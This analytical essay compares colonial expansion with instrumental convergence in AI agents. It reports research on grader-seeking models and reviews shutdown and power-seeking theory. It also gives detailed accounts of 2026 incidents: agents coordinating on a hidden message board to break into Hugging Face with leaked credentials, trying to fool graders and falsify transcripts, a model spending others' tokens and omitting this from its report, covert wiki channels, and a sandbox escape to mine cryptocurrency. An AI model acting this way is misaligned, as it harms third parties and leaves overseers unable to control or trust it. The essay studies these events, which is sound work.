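The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it saw the documents. Telling it that graders reward finishing therefore changed little, but telling it that graders reward honesty had a large effect. It seems to have acted all along as if finishing was what mattered.

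Other tests covered harmless coding-style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model became more likely during training to side with the grader against users or developers. When the documents gave two other authorities conflicting preferences, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that other researchers had trained to reward-hack, meaning to earn high scores in ways the task's designers did not intend. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the reward-hacking one.

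This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks graders want, but not that it always does. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. That was a course project on one other model, so it doesn't cancel the o3 result, but it is evidence that reward-seeking isn't automatic. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that such motivations will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so taking it no longer conflicts with its instructions.

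A habit learned in training is not quite an instrumental subgoal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys in a game. When researchers put it in an environment full of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A planner would have stopped once it had enough keys. The trained agent had learned to collect keys because they were useful, but it had come to treat them as something like an end, so their usefulness no longer limited its collecting.

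Højmark and colleagues similarly distinguish models that seek reward for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. Their experiment can't tell the two apart because both behave the same way while a grader is present. The difference would appear once the grader could no longer affect the other objective, since a model that had been seeking reward to protect that objective would have no reason to continue.

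### A choice between one outcome and three

The planning argument is supposed to let an observer predict subgoals without knowing the agent's goal. A small example shows how far this works.

Suppose an agent must take one of two branches. One leads to a single outcome, and the other, wider branch lets the agent choose among three. Since nobody knows the agent's goal, let the value it places on each outcome be a random number, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is on the wider branch three times in four. An observer should therefore bet that the agent will take the wider branch, even though the model contains no threat.

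Suppose taking the wider branch subtracts c from the value of each of its outcomes. If the single outcome is worth x, the wider branch is better when at least one of its three outcomes was originally worth more than x + c. The probability that all three fall short is (x + c)³. Integrating 1 − (x + c)³ over x from 0 to 1 − c, above which the wider branch cannot be better, gives a probability of 3/4 − c + c⁴/4. This is about 55% at c = 0.2 and 27% at c = 0.5, and it falls below 50% when c exceeds about 0.25.

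The same calculation works for a branch with more outcomes:

| Outcomes on the wider branch | No cost | Cost 0.2 | Cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 55% | 27% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Extra options can make up for a moderate loss but not a large one, because even the best possible outcome is worth only 1.

The figure of 75% doesn't depend on the values being uniform. Any four different values can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest value on the wider branch. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves a general version of this counting argument for agents that move among a finite set of states and collect rewards as they go. It shows that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Roughly, a symmetry here means that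 whatever the agent could reach through the narrow branch has a matching possibility on the wider one, so the values can be swapped as in the example. Many environments in which somebody can shut the agent down have these symmetries. Shutdown acts as a narrow branch because nothing further follows from it.

"Most" refers to the set of possible reward functions, not the probability that a given agent will seek power. An agent with a known goal either takes the wider branch or doesn't, and developers don't pick goals at random. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) defends the tradition but likewise describes the results as tendencies across the space of goals, not as facts about a fixed agent. The 2021 theorem also concerns optimal behaviour, and trained models are rarely optimal at anything.

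Later work weakened that assumption. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to a broad class of decision-makers that can be given different objectives. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued that an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training would probably act to avoid shutdown in a new situation. As Clark notes, their result is also analytic, and it assumes that training has given the agent a goal.

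Costs complicate the general argument more than they may seem to, because their effect depends on how much the values an agent assigns to outcomes differ. If the four outcomes are worth 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75, an agent will never choose the wider branch at a cost of 0.2, whichever outcome has which value. If one outcome is worth 1 and the others nothing, the agent will still choose the wider branch three times in four at any cost below 1. So an agent with an all-or-nothing goal will accept costs that would deter one that finds most outcomes acceptable, and counting possible goals doesn't show which kind of agent somebody has built.

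### How strong the bias is and how far it goes

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined how an agent would choose if its desires were picked at random. He found that random desires bias the agent towards certain choices without guaranteeing them, and that the strength of a bias depends on how one specifies the random draw. He found a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, as in the branching example, and another towards keeping one's desires as they are. He found no bias towards survival, so on his analysis an observer should not give "better than even odds" that the agent will make choices that promote its own survival.

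Clark replies that the case for self-protection does not depend on drawing goals at random, because shutdown halfway through a task sets back the goal however common such goals are. This seems right, but it covers only goals that require the agent to keep running. A system that has finished its report, or whose operator would give the work to an equally good replacement, loses nothing by stopping. Clark also concedes that we cannot predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

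It can also be hard to say which option gives an agent more power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision trees much like the branching example and lets the agent have any final goals. He defends the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but he also proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options. A bigger budget helps with some tasks and administrator access with others. An observer often has to know the system's task to say which gives it more power over what it is trying to do, so we can't predict which it will choose just from the claim that it will seek power.

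Tarsney argues that the prediction improves for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In the branching example, this is like adding a third branch from which the agent can reach all four outcomes. If taking that branch has no downside, no goal gives the agent a reason to refuse it, since it leads to every outcome the other branches offer. If it has a downside, some goals will again favour refusal. Colonial officers never came close to such power. They chose among particular towns and rivers at considerable expense, and knowing that an agent likes power helps least in predicting choices of that kind. Cherniaev's next target was easy to predict mainly because there was one obvious city further along the road.

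Thorstad accepts much of this for the sake of argument and asks how far an agent would go to gain power. He separates the claim that power would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The usual argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. In the branching example, an agent that cares about the people it would harm faces a very high c.

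Thorstad explains that the stronger claim requires systems that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that value something else so much that achievable amounts of it would outweigh the harm. Misalignment alone is not enough, since a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. He doubts that broadly trained language models will meet either condition. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

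This is weak evidence, because a model's answer about an imaginary case may differ from what it does when a task rewards something else. The late version of o3 broke its promise in some cases where it acknowledged in its reasoning that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted. The comparison isn't quite fair to Thorstad, because this version had not had the safety training that a released product such as GPT-4o gets, but it shows that a model can understand what people want without acting on it.

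Thorstad also expects exposure to more environments to narrow the ways a model's goals can go wrong. Højmark and colleagues expect broader training to leave reward-seeking in place, because a competent reward-seeker would score well in the new environments too. Both could be right. Broad training would probably correct the agent that hoards keys, since hoarding would fail in most other games, but it wouldn't correct a model that works out what each game rewards.

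None of this establishes the catastrophic claim, and Thorstad's objection to it seems to hold. But frontier history might support a more modest lesson, which only requires an agent to pursue some extra access or resources at somebody else's expense. Thorstad grants that people pursue money and other forms of power to some degree. Breaking a promise in order to finish a coding task is closer to this than to world domination.

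### Shutdown as a threat

Shutdown and retraining can act like threats to an AI system, which makes the contrast with the frontier less sharp. For a system with a goal, the size of the threat is the probability that somebody intervenes multiplied by how much the intervention would reduce the chance of achieving the goal. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of success if left alone and 30% if interrupted, and a 10% chance of interruption. The risk of interruption lowers its overall chance of success by 5 percentage points. If the operator saves the work and restarts the system the next day, so that an interruption lowers the chance of success only to 78%, the loss shrinks to 0.2 points, and hardly any scheme to prevent shutdown would be worth the effort or the risk.

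This kind of threat exists only relative to something the system is already trying to do. Clark adds that the agent must treat its goal, and its own competence at pursuing it, as settled. An agent that thinks it may have misunderstood its task can gain from human intervention, because the intervention may correct a mistake. Deferring to humans then becomes the better choice, under some further conditions about how rational they are. Elliott Thornley's proposal for making agents accept shutdown avoids the argument differently. It deliberately gives them incomplete preferences, so that they do not rank every pair of outcomes.

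The threats that colonial officers reported also depended largely on their aims. The Khoqandi troops at Chimkent were a threat to Cherniaev only because Russia meant to keep the two towns it had just taken. He also cited the emir of Bukhara's rumoured designs on Tashkent, which were a danger because he wanted the city himself. In both cases Russia could have removed the threat by wanting less. Glenelg did roughly this when he gave up Queen Adelaide Province.

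Physical danger, however, gave people reason to fear an attack regardless of their other goals. This was true of the settlers whom Xhosa forces killed in 1834 and of the Xhosa whose homesteads colonial troops had burned. Most people value staying alive for its own sake, whereas in the AI argument continued operation matters only as a means. This difference is real, but it is smaller than the contrast between having an enemy and having none, and it concerns individual survival more than the reasons officers gave for annexing the next district.

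A bigger difference is who poses the threat. Cherniaev could fight Khoqand while depending on St Petersburg, and an officer who protected a town from its neighbours was at least doing part of his job. The people who can shut an AI system down are usually the people it works for, so a system that protects its task from interruption is usually acting against its own superiors.

The closest colonial counterpart of shutdown is therefore an order to stop, which an officer could also treat as an obstacle. Cherniaev left his failed assault out of three reports. Clark expects something similar from a system with a settled goal. Without attacking anyone, it could comply, make itself indispensable or influence the people who can stop it, and it would choose whichever was easiest. Some of these responses harm nobody directly, so a system could care about human welfare and still try to ensure that nobody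 ever used the off switch.

This makes the AI case worse than the colonial one in one respect, because self-protection puts the agent in conflict with the centre from the start. An operator can do something partly comparable to making peace with the neighbours. Saving the system's work and limiting the disruption from interruptions removes much of its reason to resist them. This doesn't change the system's reasons for seeking the second processor, which were unrelated to shutdown.

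### One subgoal in many places

Border dangers varied from place to place. Cattle raids gave a farmer on the Fish River much more reason to call for troops than a farmer near Cape Town, and they had nothing to do with the road to Chimkent. Officers also differed in temperament, so a cautious one could hold a dangerous post without advancing.

Suppose each of 1,000 colonial officers independently has a 1% chance of being the sort who takes what he was not told to take. On average there will be ten such officers, and there will almost certainly be at least one. Copies of one AI model, however, all come from the same training. If there is a 1% chance that training has left a model with that habit, and the model runs as 1,000 copies, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no copy has the habit and a 1% chance that they all do.

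Real models will fall between these extremes. A subgoal that comes from planning depends on each copy's task, so the copy with a deadline may reserve a second processor while another copy has no use for one. Habits from training also depend on circumstances. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, since a model might think about graders in a long coding task but never in ordinary conversation. But when copies of the same model do similar work in unconnected offices, they may develop the same subgoal even though no local danger explains it.

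Testing one copy should therefore reveal a lot about the others, which was never true of officers. But a reward-seeking model has reason to do well on the test. Højmark and colleagues describe models that identified the choice between user and grader as a test. One sided with the user because it predicted that the graders would reward this, and its copies would probably have done the same on that test.

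## What AI agents sought in the incidents of 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nearly all of them were copies of one OpenAI research model. OpenAI had given each agent its own security test and had not asked any of them to attack another company. This is the best-documented case of AI agents taking access that nobody gave them, so it is useful for checking whether such gains grow the way colonial frontiers did.

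### From a missing file to Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it, the trouble began during training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that linked to documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through a package store, a service OpenAI ran so that agents could install software. On 12 May a different agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It guessed that some other agent might have the file and left a note in the package store asking for it. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May agents were using tips from the board to reach the internet.

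In June the same thing happened during ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, a model must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. On 26 June agents working on these tasks obtained administrator rights over the package store. An alert the next day led OpenAI's staff to the evaluation, but the responders on duty advised that it didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the messages, and restarted its security evaluations on 7 July.

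Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used message logs and transcripts to reconstruct what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. On 8 July an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 worked out that the flaw it had to use could not yield its flag. It asked for ideas where other agents could see the request, and within a few hours more than fifty had joined in. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

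Within hours, the agents had solved their original problem because they could calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. Submitting it would have earned full marks. But the paper that describes ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents spent the next few days trying to fool a check that wasn't there. From 9 July, a new agent with the same impossible task and a much larger budget handed out work to hundreds of others. Some tried to tamper with the grading, some to falsify their own transcripts, and some to swap the target program for an easier one.

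The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. On 11 July agents combined credentials with previously unknown software flaws and began running commands on the company's servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. About 700 agents took part, and they also downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

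Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alert that day started the investigation that connected the two events. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

### What the attackers wanted

Most of this seems to have started when agents failed at their assigned tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

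Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in its busiest hour, and found that about 60 were mainly motivated by the scorer and about 30 by solutions. Of the 100, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier runs, and 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure more broadly. Early coverage assumed that the agents were stealing answers, with Fortune (2026) reporting in July that they had hacked Hugging Face because it held the answers to the test. OpenAI also calls looking up solutions a primary driver.

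This difference matters for the comparison with frontiers because an agent with one task needs only one answer and has no reason to continue after finding it. Knowledge of how to fool the scorer would have helped every agent on the board, whatever its task, so some agent could always use more of it.

Some agents drifted further from their assignments. OpenAI observed that they stopped reasoning about what would help with their own tasks and sought access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. One agent noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Even the agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers had only a vague idea of what it would gain. It reasoned that the earlier runs might all have failed, but their logs could still contain something new.

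Some other agents refused, but this was rare. One read the board, called the attack "clearly unethical" and left. Another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner from a compromised system, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, over 90% quickly joined it, and many of them acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One hesitated over doing unauthorized harm until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It took this post from a peer for authorization, whereas Cherniaev's opening at Tashkent had come from a superior.

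### How far to trust the two investigations

Neither investigation was fully independent. OpenAI investigated itself, and its report drew partly on the work of Wijk and colleagues, who depended on data that OpenAI gave them. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on the premises over three visits. OpenAI limited the period they could examine to 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything that was not public. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own systems or how the behaviour arose in training. They could not question the research model that did most of the hacking. They wrote that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced some judgment calls, though they stood by their conclusions.

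Critics thought these terms were too narrow. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who said that such groups have access "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and want to stay in the company's good graces.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues caught the model making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied. The message counts are fairly reliable because they come from logs. After tracing a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, though the transcripts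 record only a little over 90% of it because many have gaps. The figures on motives are less reliable because GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the categories and nobody had time to check them in detail.

### A wallet, a wiki and a mining operation

On 26 June, the same day that agents took over the package store, another internal OpenAI model took something much smaller, test tokens from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet. Its task was to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get the code running on a test version of the Ethereum network, where every transaction costs a small fee in test tokens, but the prompt gave it none. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model tried to get free tokens and failed, then checked 362 wallets whose recovery phrases were public until it found one with enough tokens. It considered whether it had permission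 to spend them, and decided that doing so was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It paid the fees, finished the job and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered this on 25 September, while auditing old runs. The company concluded that the main risk lay in the model's reasoning, because it had relied on its own guess about the harm instead of getting the owner's consent.

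The wiki case looks more like the message board in the package store. DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Researchers from Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there, many containing tips for cheating on OpenAI's evaluation tasks. SiliconANGLE reported that some pages let agents work out when their sessions were about to end. OpenAI told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. Reuters later reported that agents had used at least ten more sites for unauthorized communication.

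According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents started posting on 24 May, and a moderator noticed and began cleaning up on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages and started making backup copies, and one agent posted a notice telling the others where to look. Apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July, the edits stopped on 22 June, the day after visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the site.

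The oldest of these cases is ROME, an agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team described it in *Let It Flow* (2025), which is mostly about software for training agents by reinforcement learning in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, ROME got outside its sandbox and mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors that the team had allocated to its training. The researchers wrote that this kind of behaviour "arose without any explicit instruction".

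ROME is probably the weakest evidence of the four, even though it sounds like a textbook example of a machine seeking money and computing power. An instrumental subgoal has to serve some other goal. In the wallet incident, the tokens went toward a fee the model had to pay to finish its task. It is much harder to see how mined cryptocurrency would help ROME, an agent whose jobs included making travel plans. The mining may have served a goal that nobody has identified, or it may have been a stray habit that served none.

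### Whether one gain led to the next

| Case | What set it off | What the agents sought | Did one gain lead to another? | Was there a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Tasks that no model had solved | Knowledge of the scorer, then credentials and access | Yes, repeatedly | Disqualification, by a check that did not exist |
| Test wallet | No tokens to pay a fee | Enough tokens to finish | No | No |
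| German wiki | Evaluation tasks | Tips, and warning of when sessions would end | Partly, through the backup pages | A moderator deleting pages |
| ROME | Unclear | Processors and cryptocurrency | Unclear | None known |

Only the Hugging Face agents went from one gain to another as officers did. The message board helped them reach the internet, where they found credentials, and the credentials helped them get into servers that held more credentials. But while an officer whose advance succeeded faced a new problem, the agents mostly kept going because their first problem remained. When they couldn't learn from one system how to satisfy the imaginary check, they tried another.

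Getting the flag they wanted did create a new problem for the agents in that way. They described themselves as "poisoned" once they had seen the calculated flag, because they expected the scorer to find it in their transcripts and disqualify them. Many then worked on ways to erase or disguise the evidence. This resembles the self-made danger at Chimkent, except that the Khoqandi troops were real and the threat the agents expected was not.

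In these cases, the agents came closest to defending a border when they made backup pages on the wiki. They had occupied someone else's site, and when its moderator started to remove them, they spread to new pages to protect what they had written. The moderator became a threat only because of this earlier occupation.

Colonial governments usually kept what their officers took, but the Hugging Face agents showed little interest in keeping what they gained. The agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that the company's servers were connected to its own test, and it seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, one agent told the board that this line of work was dead, and another decided to wait. Still, a gain could outlast the agents that made it. On 19 July, copies of a different OpenAI model came across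 material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package store.

The agents also weighed their own survival against other goals. Some of the group's experiments were likely to end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing. The organizers looked for volunteers that had little budget left or were already poisoned, and pressured the reluctant ones. One agent had a very large budget remaining but concluded that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was rational. Another, whose prospects were still good, abandoned a risky experiment because it put the chance of ruining its task at perhaps over 20% and the possible benefit at under 5%. Both decisions fit the theory of instrumental convergence quite well, since under that theory agents value continued operation only as a means, but they fit badly with the simpler idea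 that AI agents will try to survive whatever their situation.

Officers also differed from the AI agents in their willingness to share. Cherniaev reportedly didn't want to share the glory of Tashkent, whereas PHASEONE10841 sent its notes to a successor and told it what the others had learned.

### No hunger, and nothing without a prompt

A common objection is that none of this resembles ambition, because an AI model has no desire for resources and does nothing until somebody prompts it. Fortune pointed out that the Hugging Face agents were not pursuing a goal they had chosen themselves. TechRadar argued that such models do exactly what their makers designed them to do. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, told Reuters that it was important not to blame the AI, which was only doing what it was created to do.

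The first half of the objection is true but doesn't help much, because the argument about instrumental subgoals requires only that a model have a goal, and the prompt gave it one. The model that took the test tokens had no use for money until someone gave it an app to finish.

The second half conflates two things a prompt can do, setting a task and authorizing the means. The ExploitGym instructions told agents to use one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and the attack went ahead anyway. If the agents had only been following orders too literally, they would have stopped at the specified flaw. Many prompts also came from other agents, and once agents can set each other tasks, a human prompt is needed only at the start. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had assignments that traced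 back to a single coordinating agent.

The objection is partly right about responsibility. OpenAI chose the tasks, including the impossible ones, and ran the agents without the safeguards that its customers' versions have. Those safeguards appear to matter. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the company's production setup, meaning the standard instructions and surrounding software. Such a large drop is hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to seek access.

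The result is preliminary, though, and "could fall" describes a favourable case. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in July, and even if a small probability falls a hundredfold, a few exceptions can remain among that many. A few might be enough, since one agent's discovery of the credentials opened the way for hundreds of others.

### Reward hacking or instrumental convergence

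OpenAI classifies the Hugging Face attack in July mainly as reward hacking, because the agents were trying to cheat their way to a passing score. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, saw "early forms of instrumental convergence" in an earlier OpenAI model that got round its restrictions to complete tasks, and people could make the same case about the July attack.

Both labels can apply to the same agent, because reward hacking describes what an agent is trying to achieve and instrumental convergence describes what it acquires in the process. A model that copies an answer from a public web page is reward hacking without acquiring anything of general use. The wallet model acquired money but used it to do its assigned job, so "reward hacking" fits it poorly. The Hugging Face agents fit both labels. Of the 100 whose motives Wijk and colleagues examined, 97 were interested in the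 scorer and 66 in credentials or infrastructure more broadly, so at least 63 were interested in both.

Those numbers support the convergence thesis less than they seem to. The thesis is about agents with very different goals, but nearly all the agents on the board were trying to pass the same test, so it isn't surprising that they looked for the same things.

Comparing separate tasks is a better test. Agents tried to get onto the internet in both a blocked spreadsheet task and an impossible hacking task. An agent that needed the missing protein file already had internet access, and it used somebody else's exposed login token to look for the file. In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one, and the agent ended up giving itself full control of the machine. These tasks have almost nothing in common except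 that the agent was stuck, and in each case it looked for wider access, which is roughly what the thesis predicts.

Training could also produce this behavior without any such general tendency. All of these agents came from one company, which found that probing for unintended access had increased during training, so they may have shared a habit that happened to suit many tasks. The cases are also a biased sample, because they became public when someone noticed an agent misbehaving. An agent that hit the same obstacle, reported it and stopped would not have made the news. The incidents therefore show that agents with ordinary assignments sometimes seek money and access, but not how often.

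Neither label explains why the agents helped each other to their own detriment. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating through improvised channels came from training models to work in teams, which may be part of the explanation.

An experiment could help distinguish a plan from a habit. Researchers could give agents the same impossible tasks and tell them, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted access only to pass the test would submit the flag and stop. If some kept collecting credentials, the goal of passing would no longer explain their behavior. Researchers could test GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and is publicly available, unlike the research model that led it.

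## Land compared with data, computing power and access

When a colonial officer took land, the people who had been using it lost the use of it. The land also brought the colony new neighbours, needed soldiers to hold it, and was harder to defend the further it lay from home. The digital resources that AI agents take share anywhere from almost none to several of these properties, so how well the comparison holds depends on the resource.

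### Why one annexation led to another

Land is a rival resource, meaning that one person's use of it leaves less for others. Grass that settlers' sheep ate on the Cape frontier could not feed Xhosa cattle, so each time the colony took land, the people who lost it had a reason to take it back. Each annexation also moved the border, as Galbraith described.

A governor who annexes land has to guard the new border. Suppose he holds a circular territory with a radius of 200 km and keeps a post on every 50 km of border. The border is 2π × 200, or about 1,257 km, so he needs about 25 posts. If he annexes a buffer 100 km deep all the way round to keep raiders at a distance, the border grows to about 1,885 km and needs about 38 posts. He can stop there if the buffer stays empty. If farmers settle in it, as they did in the belt that the Cape's governor cleared in 1819, they will want a buffer too.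 Each further 100 km adds another 12 or 13 posts, however large the territory already is.

That alone wouldn't ruin him, because the buffer raised the number of posts by half but more than doubled the area, from about 126,000 to 283,000 square kilometres. If every square kilometre yielded the same tax and every post cost the same to supply, the larger territory would be easier to afford. But if the cost of supplying a post is proportional to its distance from the centre, the total bill for the posts grows 2.25 times, as much as the area. If the cost rises faster than distance, because pack animals eat part of what they carry, each new ring of land yields less tax relative to its supply costs than the last.

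The economist Kenneth Boulding described the military version of this problem in *Conflict and Defense* (1962) and called it the loss-of-strength gradient. The further from home a country fights, the less of its strength it can use. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes his diagram, which places two countries, A and B, on a line and shows the military power of each along it.

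Suppose A and B are 1,000 km apart. A has a strength of 100 at home, B has 60, and each loses 5 for every 100 km it travels. They are evenly matched 900 km from A, where both have a strength of 55. At B's capital A would lose, 50 to 60. Now suppose A builds a base halfway to B, from which it can send out a force of 90. That force reaches B's capital with a strength of 65 and wins.

The gradient limits expansion, but a state can offset it with a forward base, which is itself land the state has to take. Cherniaev used Aulie-Ata as such a base when he fell back on it after failing to take Chimkent in July 1864. A state that keeps building bases can expand well beyond the point where distance alone would have stopped it, as long as it can supply them.

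Expansion can also shorten a border. Suppose two square territories, each 200 km on a side, face each other across a gap of 100 km. Filling the gap removes the two facing sides, a total of 400 km, and adds 200 km of border at the ends. The total border falls from 1,600 km to 1,400 km, so the governor needs four fewer posts. Filling a 200 km gap would save no posts, and filling a wider one would require more. Russia's advance began as a plan to join two lines of forts, but Miliutin soon complained that Cherniaev had extended the frontier too far.

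A coast or an impassable mountain range can help in the same way. But a shorter border is not always easier to hold, as D'Urban found when his line on the Kei River enclosed the people he had been fighting.

### Four kinds of digital resource

Software is the least like land. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that once somebody has downloaded a file, they can copy and share it at almost no cost, even if the website removes the original. This is true of data, programs and a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 downloaded four private code repositories. The company still had all four and could use them, but they were no longer secret, which can do serious harm. Recovering the downloaded files couldn't undo that loss, because there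 could always be another copy, whereas Khoqand might have hoped to undo the loss of a town by retaking it.

Computing power differs from data because a processor can do only so much work in a second, so if one program is using all of it, another has to wait. A processor also needs electricity and cooling while it runs. An intruder usually leaves the owner to pay for these, much as frontier officers left the capital to pay their expenses. Software also depends on computing power, since a stolen model does nothing until a processor runs it.

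Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, are harder to classify. Two people can use the same password at once, so it isn't rival, though the machine it opens may be. The owner can also cancel it from anywhere, which wasn't possible with a town. But access resembles land in a way that software doesn't, because gaining some can bring more within reach, much as occupying one piece of land opens a way to the next. In July, agents used credentials to enter servers, where they found more credentials.

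The set of systems an agent can enter next can grow faster than a border on a map. A circular territory with five times the area has only about 2.2 times the border. But if every system an agent enters contains working credentials for two systems it has not yet entered, each entry uses one opening and supplies two, so an agent with 10 systems has 11 openings and an agent with 50 has 51. Real networks offer fewer openings, since many credentials lead nowhere or back to the same place. Even so, geometry does not force this frontier to shrink relative to what the agent already holds.

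Those leads, however, give an agent the opportunities of a border with little of the danger. An officer in Chimkent had to worry about an attack from Tashkent, whereas a server that an agent has not entered does not attack the ones it has. This removes Galbraith's reason for expanding, which was to end the danger across the border, and leaves the instrumental reason, which is that further access would help the agent reach its goal.

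Money is rival, since an owner can't spend what an agent has already spent. Unlike land, it has no adjacent territory and doesn't need troops to hold it, and an agent can exchange it for data, computing power or access. An agent that rents a server takes computing power off the market, but it does so without breaking in and with the owner's consent.

| Resource | Rival? | Does one gain lead to the next? | What does holding it require? | Does distance weaken control? |
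|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes | Yes, through new neighbours and forward bases | Posts and soldiers | Yes |
| Software and model weights | No | Rarely, unless the files contain credentials | Storage | No |
| Computing power and electricity | Yes | Sometimes, through connected machines | Power, cooling and repairs, usually at the owner's expense | Very little |
| Credentials and access | Mostly not | Often | The owner's failure to cancel them | Very little |
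| Money | Yes | Only by paying for something else | Control of an account | Very little |

The last column shows the largest difference between land and the other resources. A copy of a model reasons just as well on a server in another country, so an AI agent avoids the loss of strength over distance that eventually stopped many armies. It also has one less reason to take the next place, because it doesn't need a forward base to make up for that loss.

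### How physical computing power is

The objection that digital resources are not physical, which people sometimes raise against the whole comparison, is wrong about computing power. It is right about software in the sense that matters, because copying software leaves the original where it was.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. These four companies and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of that is for future leases, some of which last 30 years. The total is a rough guide because each company counts differently and some of the spending is unrelated to data centres.

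The electricity used for computing is just as tangible. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and expects this to roughly double by 2030, to around 3% of world electricity demand. Consumption at data centres specializing in AI grew by 50% in 2025.

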